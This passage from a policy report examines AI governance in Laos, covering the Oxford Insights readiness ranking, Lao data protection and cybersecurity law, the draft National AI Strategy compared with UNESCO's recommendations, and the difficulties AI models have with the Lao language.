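Phasing matters because Laos cannot afford to do everything at once, and some steps depend on others. A primary school needs a connection and a trained teacher before it can use online AI lessons, and developers need reliable Lao text before they can build a good Lao system. Neither the executive summary nor Burkhanov's speech gives dates or costs for any step.

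According to Orlowski, participants in the October 2025 roundtable were split almost equally between pursuing many goals at once and completing a few before starting on others. A broad programme attracts investors and builds momentum, while a narrow one is easier to carry out with limited staff. They discussed a compromise in which the government would keep a broad vision but concentrate its money on data infrastructure, training and the capacity to govern AI. These three priorities are close to UNESCO's, which is some evidence that the diagnosis is sound, though the ministry was a partner in both exercises.

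### The Oxford Insights ranking

UNESCO does not rank countries, so news reports and business groups often use the Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who wrote the 2025 edition, ranked Laos 125th of 195 countries. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Laos Advances AI Governance and National Health AI Initiatives* (2026) reports this correctly, but Orlowski gives the total as 172. Iida, Rahim and colleagues published a corrected version of the index in January 2026 because the December 2025 original contained wrong scores and rankings.

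The index measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Iida and colleagues group 69 indicators into six pillars, each scored from 0 to 100. Cambodia and Viet Nam, neighbours that have also carried out UNESCO's assessment, both scored higher than Laos overall.

| Pillar | What it covers | Laos (125th) | Cambodia (118th) | Viet Nam (45th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | A national AI policy, with resources and international cooperation | 19.50 | 19.50 | 53.50 |
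| AI infrastructure | Computing power, networks and data | 38.21 | 32.77 | 57.41 |
| Governance | Principles and rules that protect rights | 45.17 | 53.38 | 88.05 |
| Public sector adoption | Use of AI and digital services by the government | 18.21 | 36.25 | 73.21 |
| Development and diffusion | AI companies, research and skills | 20.94 | 26.19 | 47.03 |
| Resilience | Handling of social, economic and security risks | 36.76 | 37.78 | 43.28 |

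In ASEAN, only Myanmar and Timor-Leste rank lower than Laos. The US-ASEAN Business Council gives Laos an overall score of 29.18, slightly below the 29.8 simple average of its six pillar scores. The index seems to weight some pillars more than others, because France's overall score is also below its pillar average.

UNESCO found that Lao infrastructure is poor. In the ranking, Laos scores higher than Cambodia on infrastructure but much lower on government use of AI and digital services, even though the ministry has launched many digital systems. The ranking also covers resilience, which includes whether a government monitors new risks to national security as AI spreads, a subject that UNESCO's questionnaire hardly covers.

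The index is much less useful for identifying causes. A minister could not use its score of 20.94 for development and diffusion to decide what to fund, because the score does not show that university departments work in isolation or that few Lao researchers help to build Lao datasets. The index's agreement with UNESCO is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because UNESCO uses the index as a benchmark.

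The ranking also cannot show whether Laos has improved since earlier years. Until 2025, the index measured only how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Iida and colleagues then broadened its scope and changed the method. Future changes will also need careful interpretation, because the policy capacity pillar gives points for a clear national vision for AI. Laos would probably gain points by adopting its National AI Strategy, even if connections in schools and villages had not improved.

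## Lao law on data, online speech and AI

The country report's main legal finding was that no Lao law covers transparency, accountability or redress in the use of AI. The cybercrime law, the data protection law and a decree on digital government regulate data and computing in general, but UNESCO found no provisions on AI in any of them. It reported that recent constitutional amendments and draft policies on digital transformation refer to AI, and it wanted the government to turn these references into clear legal mechanisms.

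The rules include laws passed by the National Assembly, decrees issued by the government, and decisions issued by ministries. Decrees and decisions don't need a vote in the Assembly, so they are quicker to adopt but also easier to withdraw.

### AI and the 2025 Constitution

UNESCO's point about the constitutional amendments is hard to confirm. The National Assembly amended 62 articles and added five in March 2025, according to *Constitutional Amendments in Lao PDR* (2026) by Fukuda, a legal scholar who used to work for the UN in Laos. The English translation of the National Assembly's *Constitution of the Lao People's Democratic Republic* (2025) does not mention AI. Articles 14, 15 and 24 commit the state to promoting science, technology and innovation, and Article 46 gives citizens the right to use scientific and technological advances.

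UNESCO may have counted these general references to technology, or the translator may have translated a term in the Lao original loosely. In either case, a promise to promote technology doesn't help someone challenge a decision made by a computer.

### The data protection law

The Law on Electronic Data Protection, No. 25/NA of 12 May 2017, comes closest to regulating AI, because systems that assess people need data about them. The Ministry of Technology and Communications enforces it. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, a law firm with an office in Laos, the law divides electronic data into three classes:

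- **General data:** anyone may use or disclose it without consent if they name the source.
- **Sensitive data:** this includes financial information and medical histories, and anyone who collects, uses or discloses it needs the person's consent.
- **Prohibited data:** this covers race, ethnicity, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual behaviour, criminal records and information that may affect national stability or public order. Nobody may collect, use or disclose it electronically.

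The ban on prohibited data is so broad that, read literally, it would stop the police from keeping criminal records on a computer. Officials presumably rely on exceptions or do not apply the ban to themselves. The ban could also make discrimination harder to detect, because developers usually need to know which people in the test data belong to an ethnic minority to check whether a system treats minorities worse.

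People have the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, correct it, stop its transfer and have it deleted. Anyone who sends a person's data abroad needs that person's consent. An organisation that breaks these rules may have to pay damages, and serious violations can lead to criminal penalties. The fine for using prohibited data or transferring data without consent is only 15 million kip, about $700, which would hardly deter a bank or telephone company.

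The law requires organisations to check the security of their systems every year, but not to assess how a new system might affect people's privacy. After a data breach, they must notify LaoCERT, the ministry's computer emergency team. They do not have to tell the people whose data leaked.

The law applies to ministries as well as companies, so the Ministry of Technology and Communications must also police the digital services it builds for the government.

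Digital Watch's *Laos' law on electronic data protection No. 25/NA* describes the law as covering foreign organisations with no physical presence in Laos, but Tilleke & Gibbins finds no express rule to that effect. This matters because foreign platforms dominate the Lao market.

Laos has probably not yet revised its 2017 data protection law, although Orlowski reports a revision in 2023. Tilleke & Gibbins treats the 2017 law as still in force and says the ministry is considering a revision. The amendment also appears in the Assembly's draft legislative plan for 2026 to 2030, according to Rajah & Tann's *Regional Round-Up 2025* (2026), a review by a network of Asian law firms.

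### Cybercrime and cybersecurity

The Assembly approved amendments to the cybercrime law after UNESCO's assessment, at a session that ended on 21 October 2026. Xinhua's *Lao parliament wraps up 2nd ordinary session with key plans, law approvals* (2026) reports the approval but gives no details of the changes. Laos had signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime a year earlier, according to The Star's *Laos signs UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). The amendments may be partly intended to bring Lao law into line with the convention, but Xinhua does not link the two.

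Laos also has a new Law on Cybersecurity. The Assembly approved it on 25 June 2025, according to KPL's *National Assembly Approves 10 Key Laws to Boost National Development* (2025). The government published it in the official gazette on 20 March 2026, two months after UNESCO launched the country report.

Unlike the laws UNESCO listed, this one provides for AI, though as a tool for the state. Asia IP's *Laos publishes new law on cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it creates a National Cybersecurity Operations System, which is to use specialist staff, big data analytics and AI to watch for threats around the clock. Organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, must connect to the system. The law does not specify whether the system is already running.

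Many countries use AI to detect network intrusions, which is different from monitoring citizens. But to be sure that officials use the system only for security, people would need to know what data it collects and who may search it. KPL's *National Assembly Reviews Draft Law on Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that Assembly members discussed the law's name, the conditions for business licences and a shortage of trained staff. It reports no comments about privacy.

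The law also requires organisations of every size to report incidents immediately, back up their data and send the ministry a report every January. Those that provide services or spread information online must register with the ministry, even if they are non-profit. Dino Santaniello, a consultant, told Asia IP that the ministry would probably need to clarify how far the non-profit category extends. A broad reading could cover a village association with a public web page. The penalties are also unclear because the law leaves the details to later regulations.

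### Rules on online content

Lao limits on online speech start with the Constitution. Article 45 protects freedom of speech, assembly and association only when people exercise them within the law, so an ordinary statute can narrow these freedoms. Article 23 prohibits any use of the media that harms national interests, traditional customs or the dignity of the Lao people. These terms are broad enough to cover much ordinary criticism.

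Security officials have a leading role in internet policy. Vilay Lakhamfong, a deputy prime minister and the minister of public security, chaired the National Internet Committee's annual review in December 2025, according to The Star's *Laos seeks to have secure cybersecurity and combat online fraud* (2025). In February 2026 the cabinet instructed the authorities to stop scammers and "online defamation targeting the Party and State", according to the Vientiane Times' *Govt approves 10-year development strategy, legal reforms*.

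A deputy technology minister, Keovisouk Solaphom, took a milder line in November. He urged agencies to answer false and defamatory posts by publishing corrections in official media, according to Xinhua's *Laos holds seminar to boost cybersecurity capacity* (2026). The seminar's priorities included registering telephone numbers and linking the registration databases to government and banking systems. This would help investigators trace fraudsters, but it could also help them identify anonymous critics.

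The ministry regulates online businesses through two decisions of 29 September 2025. Decision No. 3643 covers digital technology businesses, including those that manage databases. According to Rajah & Tann, Decision No. 3648 makes platforms that connect buyers and sellers responsible for the integrity of transactions and the security of the data they handle. Asia IP notes that it also covers foreign platforms that earn money from users in Laos. Neither account mentions a duty to explain how a platform's algorithms rank products or screen customers.

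### Decrees and laws in draft

The digital government decree that UNESCO listed as an existing rule is different from the planned decree on digital transformation, which Burkhanov described as a draft and expected in 2025. It is unclear whether the government has since issued the planned decree.

Laos did not appear to have a separate AI law by late 2026. Orlowski reported that officials were drafting "AI governance instruments", which could mean a law, a decree or guidelines. The Assembly's draft plan for 2026 to 2030 contains 90 laws, 20 of them new. Rajah & Tann names ten of the new laws. None of those is about AI, but one of the other ten could be.

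Some of the planned laws would still affect how the state uses AI. A new Law on Administrative Procedure would give people a legal framework for challenging official decisions, and a Law on Evidence would set standards for how courts handle digital evidence. The Ministry of Public Security is also preparing a planned law on citizen identification cards as part of a move towards digital identity. If digital identity comes first, officials could link records across the government before citizens have a clear way to contest the results.

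### When a computer refuses a public service

Suppose a woman applies online for a welfare payment. Software checks her application against government records, wrongly classifies her household as earning too much, and rejects the application. Lao law would help her in some ways but not in others.

| What she may want | Her position under existing law |
|---|---|
| To know that software made the decision | No law on AI transparency requires the office to tell her |
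| To see the data about her | She has a right of access under the data protection law |
| To correct a wrong income figure | She has a right of correction under the same law |
| To learn how the software reached its result | She has no specific right to an explanation |
| To have an official reconsider the case | She has no specific right to human review, but can ask for it in a complaint |
| To complain | Article 42 of the Constitution gives her the right to petition the authorities, who must follow procedures set by law |
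| To receive compensation | She can seek damages if the office broke the data protection law and caused her loss |

Her chances depend on the kind of error. If the database has her income wrong, she can ask to see the record and have it corrected, then apply again. But she would first have to suspect the record was wrong, since nobody is required to tell her which data the software used.

If the data are right but the software is badly designed, she has much less protection. The software might, for example, count a one-off livestock sale as regular monthly income. Correcting her record would not help, because it is accurate. Deleting it might hurt her, since the office could reject an application with no income data. She might also be unable to claim damages under the data protection law, because the office could have followed all of that law's rules.

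Discrimination is even harder to prove. If the software used her ethnicity, the office seems to have broken the ban on prohibited data. But to prove that, she would need to know how the software worked, and she has no specific right to find out.

She could still write to the local administration or the Assembly's Standing Committee, both of which the Constitution requires to consider citizens' petitions. An official who took her complaint seriously could override the computer's output. The planned Law on Administrative Procedure could make her case depend less on an official's goodwill, especially if it required officials to give reasons for their decisions, including those made with software.

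### The human rights objection

One could object that UNESCO's work in Laos allows the government to gain a reputation for ethical AI while still restricting political speech and independent groups, even though the UNESCO Recommendation is based on human rights.

The 2025 amendments strengthen this objection. Under a new Article 11, anyone who threatens national unity or obstructs "national defense and development" shall be "severely punished". Fukuda notes that the article closely resembles one in Viet Nam's constitution. He does not expect it to limit basic rights in practice, because those rights have their own chapter. But he warns that if the Assembly interpreted threats to unity broadly, the state could punish legitimate criticism or a peaceful demonstration. The Assembly's Standing Committee has the power to interpret the Constitution, so a political body would decide whether criticism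 counts as a threat.

Independent groups face similar uncertainty. According to Fukuda, the European Union and the UN Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women have repeatedly warned of "undue restrictions" on Lao civil society. In February 2026 the cabinet approved in principle a draft decree on non-governmental organisations, but the Vientiane Times did not report its contents, so it is unclear whether the decree would loosen or tighten the restrictions. Without such restrictions, these groups might help people challenge automated decisions or find out how the police use AI.

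None of this proves that Laos uses AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, both of which the Recommendation rejects. The ban on collecting political opinions seems to make a political score illegal. But the technology ministry would have to enforce that ban against more powerful security agencies, and it is unlikely to do so without the support of an independent regulator or court.

The executive summary of UNESCO's country report does not discuss these restrictions. It describes the cybercrime law as incomplete because the law lacks provisions on AI, but does not consider whether this or other laws already give the state too much power over speech. Filling all the legal gaps it lists would not by itself stop a government from using AI to search for its critics.

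The best argument for assessing one-party states such as Laos is that UNESCO's members wanted the assessment to help states at every stage of readiness, including those with the weakest protections. UNESCO calls it a "diagnostic tool", and such a tool is most useful where protections are lacking. If UNESCO assessed only democracies, people in one-party states would have no such account of what their laws lacked, and their governments would still buy AI. Reform-minded officials and foreign donors can cite UNESCO's published finding that Laos has no law on redress when they ask for one.

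AI also harms many people who are not dissidents. If a computer wrongly refused a farmer a payment, an explanation and a human review would help the farmer under any political system. The government could grant both without giving up political control, which makes these reforms more likely than freer speech. According to Orlowski, participants in the Vientiane roundtable made a related case to officials who want growth, comparing AI governance to a seatbelt that lets a driver go faster safely.

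This reply justifies carrying out the assessment. The plans for new laws on data protection and administrative procedure suggest that some gaps could close, whether or not UNESCO prompted those plans. The reply is much weaker on surveillance and speech, because it depends on someone naming the gaps, and neither UNESCO's questionnaire nor its summary of the Lao findings covers surveillance by the state.

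The revision of the data protection law will be a good test of whether Laos accepts the human rights basis of the UNESCO Recommendation. Tilleke & Gibbins expects that the revised law may borrow from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which provides for independent regulators and limits decisions made solely by computers. The ministry could adopt the rules for companies and leave out those that restrain the state. An independent regulator with power over the police would be much stronger evidence of acceptance than rules that bind only companies.

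## The draft National AI Strategy compared with the assessment

The ministry's draft strategy includes plans for AI-specific laws, which could fill some of the gaps UNESCO found. The government does not appear to have published the draft. Most public information about its contents comes from a summary of about a page by Orlowski, the rapporteur at the October 2025 roundtable in Vientiane.

AI Singapore, a research programme, held the roundtable with the ministry and the Research Institute for Smart Technology. A grant from Google's charitable arm paid for it. Officials, educators and businesspeople took part, and a deputy minister, Saysana Sitthiphone, opened the meeting by urging Laos to prepare for AI and use it responsibly.

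Orlowski praises the draft as ambitious but honest. The ministry that wrote the draft also helped to host the event, so the praise is weaker evidence than the list of the draft's contents. That list is a paraphrase, and nobody outside the government can check it without the draft's text.

### What the draft contains

The ministry wants AI to drive digital transformation and sustainable development, and wants people to use it responsibly and ethically. It sets five ambitions:

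- prepare priority sectors to adopt AI
- reduce ethical, social and security risks
- develop economic opportunities from AI
- preserve the Lao language and cultural identity in AI systems
- strengthen Laos's role in regional and international AI governance

The measures fall under seven pillars.

| Pillar | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Legislation and governance | AI-specific legal frameworks, coordination mechanisms, data protection rules, structures for ethical oversight |
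| Human resources | AI literacy, reform of science and technology teaching, retraining for workers, recruitment of foreign experts |
| Digital and data infrastructure | Faster connections, national data centres, AI operations centres, public access to data |
| Research and development | A National AI Research Centre, university laboratories, research funding |
| AI entrepreneurship | Funding and incubation for Lao firms, market access, preferential treatment for Lao products |
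| Adoption by sector | AI in nine priority fields |
| International cooperation | Partnerships for expertise, investment and good practice, particularly within ASEAN |

The nine fields are government services, industry, agriculture, health, education, finance, transport, tourism and environmental management. Together they cover most of the Lao economy and the state's work. Mining is not listed separately, although most foreign investment goes into natural resources.

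According to Orlowski, the ministry admits in the draft that Laos has little AI capacity of its own, few skilled people, little data and weak networks outside cities such as Vientiane, Savannakhet and Pakse. UNESCO's assessment is similar. The ministry also lists advantages, including a young population, growing industry and a position in the middle of the Mekong region.

Orlowski calls the plan "primarily state-led", and the preference for Lao products is a good example. This preference could give local developers the customers they lack in a market dominated by foreign platforms, but it could also leave a hospital or tax office with a worse system than it could have bought abroad, which would hurt patients and taxpayers. The outcome depends largely on whether Lao products would have to meet the same accuracy and safety standards as foreign ones, which Orlowski's summary does not cover.

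The ministry intends to revise the strategy as the country's wider digital plans develop. This is sensible for a ten-year plan about a technology that changes within months. But officials could also quietly drop a commitment in a later version, so the strategy would need dated targets for anyone to notice.

### The cabinet decision of September 2026

Sonexay Siphandone, then prime minister, chaired the cabinet meeting of 22–23 September. Xinhua reported that the cabinet approved the draft AI strategy and a satellite strategy, both covering 2026 to 2035. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing the Vientiane Times, reported that the approval was only in principle.

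Approval in principle seems to be routine in Laos and does not suggest that the draft was in trouble. The Vientiane Times reported that the cabinet had also approved in principle, earlier in the year, a socio-economic strategy that likewise covers 2026 to 2035.

The government's main aims for AI, according to Российская газета, are to build infrastructure and databases and to train Lao specialists. The cabinet ordered the ministry to:

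- identify the sectors where AI could benefit Laos most
- set out conditions that would attract investment and international technology cooperation
- take account of other proposals by cabinet members

The cabinet also wanted Laos to remain neutral in technology cooperation. The newspaper does not list the other proposals or give a deadline for the revised text.

None of the reported changes concerns ethics, rights or oversight. The cabinet may have been satisfied with those parts of the draft, or journalists may have left out any changes to them. Still, the reported changes differ in emphasis from the draft, which Orlowski found put governance, ethical safeguards and gradual capacity-building ahead of rapid deployment. A ministry revising its text to please the cabinet has a clearer reason to strengthen the chapters on infrastructure and investment than the chapter on law.

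The government changed soon afterwards. By 5 October Saleumxay Kommasith was prime minister and had presented the government's priorities for the rest of the year to the National Assembly. Xinhua's *Lao gov't sets key 2026 priorities to drive growth* (2026) lists them as food production, infrastructure repairs, minerals, large investment projects, tourism, revenue and monetary stability. The AI strategy was not among them, which is unsurprising after a season of floods and landslides. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced the strategy's final adoption.

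The ministry is already acting while the strategy is still a draft. At a national media congress in July 2026, Santisouk, the technology minister, said the government was speeding up work on AI infrastructure to modernise the media and improve public services, according to the Vientiane Times' *Technology ministry ramps up AI infrastructure*. The draft's nine fields do not include journalism.

### The draft and UNESCO's recommendations

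The table below compares the draft with UNESCO's main advice and the findings behind it. "Matched" means the draft has a measure with the same aim. "Partly matched" means the draft covers the subject but, as far as outsiders can tell, lacks the specific step UNESCO advised. The table does not use "absent", because a measure missing from a one-page summary may still be in the draft.

| UNESCO's advice or finding | Draft strategy | Result |
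|---|---|---|
| Create a National AI Council or give its task to an existing body | "Coordination mechanisms", with no body named | Partly matched |
| Turn general references to AI into clear legal protection | AI-specific legal frameworks and data protection rules; nothing known about redress | Partly matched |
| Keep investing in rural access, outreach and trust | Faster connections and AI literacy; no known rural target | Partly matched |
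| Develop datasets and language tools that reflect Lao culture | An ambition to preserve the language and identity, and research on culturally relevant uses | Matched |
| Support university teaching and research | A national research centre, university laboratories and funding | Matched |
| Monitor the new school lessons on AI and computing | Reform of teaching; nothing known about monitoring | Unknown |
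| Fund networks and data centres | Both planned; no amounts known | Partly matched |
| Strengthen cybersecurity | An ambition to reduce security risks; no specific measure known | Partly matched |
| Make computing affordable for people who work on AI | National data centres and AI operations centres; no information on price or access | Unknown |
| Few start-ups and little domestic investment | Funding, incubation and market access for Lao firms | Matched |
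| Carry out the recommendations in phases | A text open to revision; no phases known | Unknown |

The draft covers nearly every subject UNESCO raised. It matches the assessment most clearly on research, language and start-ups, where the government can act by spending money or setting up institutions. How closely it matches on law and coordination depends on decisions that the summary leaves open.

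"Coordination mechanisms", for instance, could mean a council with its own staff, universities among its members and the power to stop two ministries from buying the same dataset, or it could mean a meeting of officials twice a year. Either would fit the draft, but only the council would clearly follow UNESCO's advice. "AI-specific legal frameworks" is similarly broad. The ministry could write a law that lets people contest automated decisions, or one that offers tax breaks to AI companies and creates no rights.

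The ministry recognises the problem of rural access, but its plan to expand high-speed connectivity could miss the people who lack it. Faster 5G in Vientiane and a first 4G mast in a mountain village would both count as expansion, but the mast would do much more for the families UNESCO was worried about.

UNESCO's list of subjects and the draft's list of fields both include the environment, but they cover different things. The ministry wants to use AI to manage the environment, for example by monitoring forests or floods. UNESCO's assessors also check whether a country has a policy on the environmental effects of AI itself, including its use of land, water and energy. Such a policy would become important if Laos attracted many data centres, but Orlowski's summary does not mention one.

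### UNESCO's questions about national AI strategies

UNESCO intended its country reports to help governments write or strengthen national AI strategies. Its *Metodologia de Avaliação de Prontidão* (2023), the Portuguese edition of the readiness method, lists ten sub-questions that assessors answer about such a strategy. Few of these sub-questions have firm answers for the Lao draft.

| UNESCO's question | Lao draft | Public evidence |
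|---|---|---|
| Does it have an ethics component? | Yes | One ambition is to reduce ethical risks, and the legal pillar includes ethical oversight |
| Did a diverse team write it, including women and minorities? | Unknown | The ministry has not published a list of drafters |
| Did the drafters consult different groups? | Partly | Universities and companies discussed AI policy at the roundtable, and civil society took part in the assessment |
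| Does it refer to the effects of AI on human rights? | Unknown | Orlowski mentions ethical, social and security risks but not rights |
| Does it have a detailed implementation plan? | Unknown | Orlowski describes goals and measures but no schedule |
| Does a dedicated body lead its implementation? | Unknown | The ministry leads the drafting; no body for implementation is known |
| Does it set aside money for its measures? | Unknown | No amounts are public |
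| Does it require impact assessments before AI is used in certain areas? | Unknown | Nothing public on this |
| Does it provide for monitoring and evaluation? | Unknown | The ministry expects to revise it, but no method of review is known |
| Has anyone evaluated its efficacy? | Not yet possible | The government has not put a final strategy into effect |

The answer on consultation is only partial because discussing AI policy is different from commenting on a draft. Participants in UNESCO's 2025 meetings told assessors about conditions in Laos but may never have seen the strategy. Those at the roundtable evidently learned some of its contents, but Orlowski does not report that the ministry circulated the text or promised to respond to comments.

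Whether the strategy requires impact assessments may be the most important question for people affected by AI. Lao officials hope eventually to use AI in taxation, budgeting and the identification of citizens, according to Российская газета. A mistake in any of these could deprive someone of money or access to a service. If the strategy required impact assessments, officials would have to check such systems for errors and unfair treatment before using them. UNESCO already offers a form for this, its Ethical Impact Assessment, so the ministry could add the requirement in a sentence. Carrying it out would be harder, since ministries would need staff able to judge the answers.

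A budget would also make the strategy much more credible. Xinhua reported that by September the government had spent only 56 per cent of its planned expenditure for the year and collected 78 per cent of its revenue target, while inflation averaged 7.7 per cent. Repairs to roads damaged by the floods will compete for the same money. Without a budget, each ministry would have to find funds for its own part of the strategy, and ministries with foreign donors would probably start first.

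Some of the unknowns may soon be resolved. At the September meeting, Sonexay told ministries to turn the government's decisions into action plans with "clear responsibilities, deadlines and measurable results". If the technology ministry did this for the AI strategy, it would answer much of what UNESCO asked about implementation, leadership and evaluation. But the instruction applied to all the government's decisions, and Sonexay no longer leads the cabinet that would have to enforce it.

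UNESCO also asks the general question of whether a government plans to carry out the Recommendation through a national commission on AI ethics or by other means. The draft's "ethical oversight structures" could become such a commission. It would be useful only if its members could examine the technology ministry's own systems and publish what they found.

### The order of events

A developed draft seems to have existed by October 2025, three months before UNESCO launched the country report. On its face, this is evidence against the January headlines, because the ministry could not have based that draft on a report that did not yet exist.

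The dates are less decisive than they look because the draft described in Orlowski's roundtable report could be later than the version the ministry had in October. The report links to UNESCO's article about the January announcement, so Orlowski finished it after the launch. Orlowski wrote that the strategy was "not yet formally adopted" but gave no date for the draft.

The other reason is that the assessment and the drafting overlapped, so UNESCO could influence the draft before the assessment was published. An official answering UNESCO's questions about whether the draft had a budget, a lead body or an ethics component would have learned what UNESCO expected it to include. In the speech before the launch, Burkhanov told ministry officials that the assessment was "laying the groundwork for a national roadmap towards responsible AI".

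The early draft makes it unlikely that the government read UNESCO's report and then designed a strategy around it. The assessment may still have changed the draft during 2025.

Comparing drafts of the strategy would give better evidence. UNESCO's case would be much stronger if a draft from early 2025 had no ethical oversight and one from the end of the year did, especially if minutes or comments linked the change to the assessment. The revision ordered in September allows another comparison, since the ministry now has the full country report and could add a council, phases or a right to redress that the cabinet's draft lacked. Both versions would have to be public for anyone to compare them, and so far neither is.

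### The ASEAN Guide as another source

ASEAN also offers Laos a model, the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which it published in 2024. Like the UNESCO Recommendation, the guide is voluntary, but ASEAN wrote it mainly for companies and other organisations that build or use AI. It also advises governments to train people, support start-ups and invest in research.

Orlowski calls the ASEAN Guide a ready-made framework that Laos could adopt and adapt, then cites the UNESCO Recommendation as further "solid ground" for national rules. The draft also favours ASEAN in its pillar on international cooperation.

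Laos has practical reasons to prefer the regional text. Using it would save work for a ministry with few specialists. Companies could operate across borders more easily if neighbouring countries had similar rules, and ASEAN members would have more bargaining power with large technology firms as a bloc than alone. A small market like Laos probably gains more from this than a large one.

The draft's measures on skills, research and Lao companies fit ASEAN's advice about as well as UNESCO's, so they are poor evidence that either influenced the draft. Its protection of the Lao language is closer to UNESCO's findings, but the government regularly speaks of defending national culture and probably did not need UNESCO to suggest it.

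Legal rights would be clearer evidence of UNESCO's influence. The ASEAN Guide relies mostly on organisations to manage their own risks, while UNESCO specifically criticised Laos for having no law on transparency, accountability or redress. If the final strategy gave people a way to challenge automated decisions by the state, UNESCO would be a much more likely source than ASEAN, though the ministry might have borrowed the idea from European data protection law.

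The two texts don't conflict, and the drafters could use both. Burkhanov recommended that Laos learn from its neighbours through ASEAN while following global standards. The danger is that the ministry will adopt only the easier parts, such as ASEAN's advice to companies and UNESCO's advice on skills, and cite both organisations while leaving the government's own use of AI without limits.

Another influence is Laos's membership of the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Vientiane Times reported on in July 2026. The newspaper expected membership to help Laos carry out its development strategies while "safeguarding political, economic and cultural stability".

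### Nine fields or a few foundations

The strategy has seven pillars and covers nine fields, which would be a lot for a government short of money and specialists to carry out. The roundtable's participants split almost evenly over this breadth, and Orlowski thought it hard to weigh the benefits of acting in many areas at once against those of putting a few basics in place first.

The agriculture ministry might want a phone service that identifies crop diseases, and the health ministry might want software that helps nurses in small clinics decide which patients need a hospital. Both projects would need good Lao-language data, a mobile signal in the villages, people who can maintain the software, and rules on who is responsible for mistakes.

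If the two ministries start immediately, each will probably have to solve these problems separately. If the government builds the shared foundations first, both services will be cheaper and safer, but farmers and patients will wait longer. The foundations could also be badly designed, because nobody will have tried to use them. There is a real risk that an expensive data centre would have no customers, because few businesses in Laos use cloud computing.

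The broad approach has a political advantage because each ministry with its own field has a reason to support the strategy. A minister whose sector had to wait until 2030 might lose interest or start a separate project.

In September the cabinet ordered the ministry to identify the sectors with the most to gain. The draft already had nine priority fields, so the order suggests that ministers found the list too long or too vague. The order moved the cabinet some way towards the roundtable's compromise of a broad vision with money concentrated on a few foundations. Ministers' reported priorities also included data and training, but not the capacity to govern AI, which is the foundation that UNESCO's legal findings most support.

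Orlowski set out four paths that Laos could combine, and each raises its own difficulties:

- **Data and infrastructure:** Laos could digitise public records faster and use them to build a Lao-language dataset. It could also share computing facilities with other countries. But hospital and tax records contain sensitive personal information, which Lao law does not allow officials to use or disclose without consent. The ministry would have to remove personal details or use other records.
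- **People:** the government could teach civil servants about AI, train more teachers and expand technical education. This would take years to pay off, and newly trained specialists might leave for better-paid jobs abroad.
- **Early governance wins:** the ministry could update the data protection rules for AI, promote transparency in the public sector and set up regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under supervision and within limits.
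- **Partnerships:** Laos could make formal agreements with organisations such as the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and AI Singapore. Orlowski works for AI Singapore, which would benefit from this advice.

The governance path is probably the best value, because new rules cost far less than a data centre and would address UNESCO's main legal criticism before the government puts many systems into use. Orlowski gives administrative automation as an example of a suitable area for sandboxes, and the roundtable report treats such automation as low-risk. That is true of sorting letters by subject, but administrative automation also includes rejecting welfare applications, where an error could leave a poor family without food. The ministry would need to classify systems by what happens to people when they fail, not by whether the work is administrative.

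### Related national plans

The AI strategy will be one of several overlapping plans, which is the fragmentation UNESCO warned about. They have different end dates.

| Plan | Period | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Digital transformation programme | 2026–2030 | Networks and digital services that AI would depend on |
| Investment plan | 2026–2030 | Names AI and data centres as promising areas |
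| Socio-economic development strategy | 2026–2035 | Sets national goals for the same decade |
| National AI Strategy | 2026–2035 | Covers AI directly |
| Science, technology and innovation plan | 2026–2040 | Research, skills and innovation |

The digital transformation programme has the clearest sequence. In January 2026, Sonexay set out plans to build foundations in 2026–2027, strengthen them in 2028–2029 and hold a review in 2030, according to The Star. This resembles the concentrated approach from the roundtable. The AI strategy could follow the same phases, so that ambitious uses of AI wait until the networks are ready. But the foundation phase ends in little more than a year, and the ministry may spend part of that time revising the AI strategy. The 2030 review would be a good time for UNESCO to repeat its assessment, with five years of the strategy still to run.

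The investment plan has a different purpose. Российская газета describes the plan as part of an effort to create skilled jobs and rely less on investment in natural resources. Data centres could serve that aim only partly, because they need a lot of electricity but few permanent staff. A data centre that runs on Lao hydropower for foreign customers might be closer to another export of natural resources than to the local AI industry UNESCO wanted.

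The AI strategy and the science and innovation plan overlap most in research. Lao officials expect science and technology to raise living standards, improve public administration and contribute to national security, according to Xinhua. Both plans cover research and skilled people, so the government has to decide under which one to fund the National AI Research Centre. The centre may have a source of money if it is among the science plan's 85 projects, but it could compete with those projects for the same researchers if it appears only in the AI strategy.

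The government launched the science plan together with a National Teacher Policy on 5 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026). The joint launch makes sense because neither research nor AI will develop far if rural schools lack trained teachers. The AI strategy's reform of science teaching would also depend on the teacher policy. The technology ministry does not run the schools, so it would need the education ministry to train and place teachers. A coordinating council could help settle who pays.

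UN agencies are already working in some of the draft's nine fields. Burkhanov reported that the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and ESCAP, the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, were supporting trials of digital government, including AI services for health and agriculture. They were also testing digital tools in rural "smart villages" and running exercises with officials on how AI might change public administration.

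These trials could inform the choice the cabinet has asked the ministry to make. If a farming service works in a village with a weak signal and few confident internet users, there is a good case for making agriculture a priority. If it fails, the reasons would help the ministry decide whether to spend first on masts, training or better Lao-language data.

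## Lao-language AI models and foreign partners

Better Lao-language data would also help the country's most visible AI project, a national large language model that Chinese partners are helping to build. A large language model is an AI system that learns to read and write from large amounts of text. Lao civil servants have had a large language model in their official chat service since April 2026, five months before the cabinet approved the draft strategy.

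### Why AI models have trouble with Lao

Little Lao text exists in digital form. *LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also describes a shortage of labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer. Lin, Fu and colleagues faced the same shortage in their earlier paper, *LaoPLM*, and had to build their own dataset for classifying Lao texts.

The script is another difficulty because Lao is written without spaces between words, so software has to predict where each word ends. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and they usually split unfamiliar scripts into many more tokens than English. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepSEA*, a Google Research project, that GPT-5 uses nearly seven times as many tokens for Lao as for English, while Gemini 3 Pro uses 2.3 times as many.

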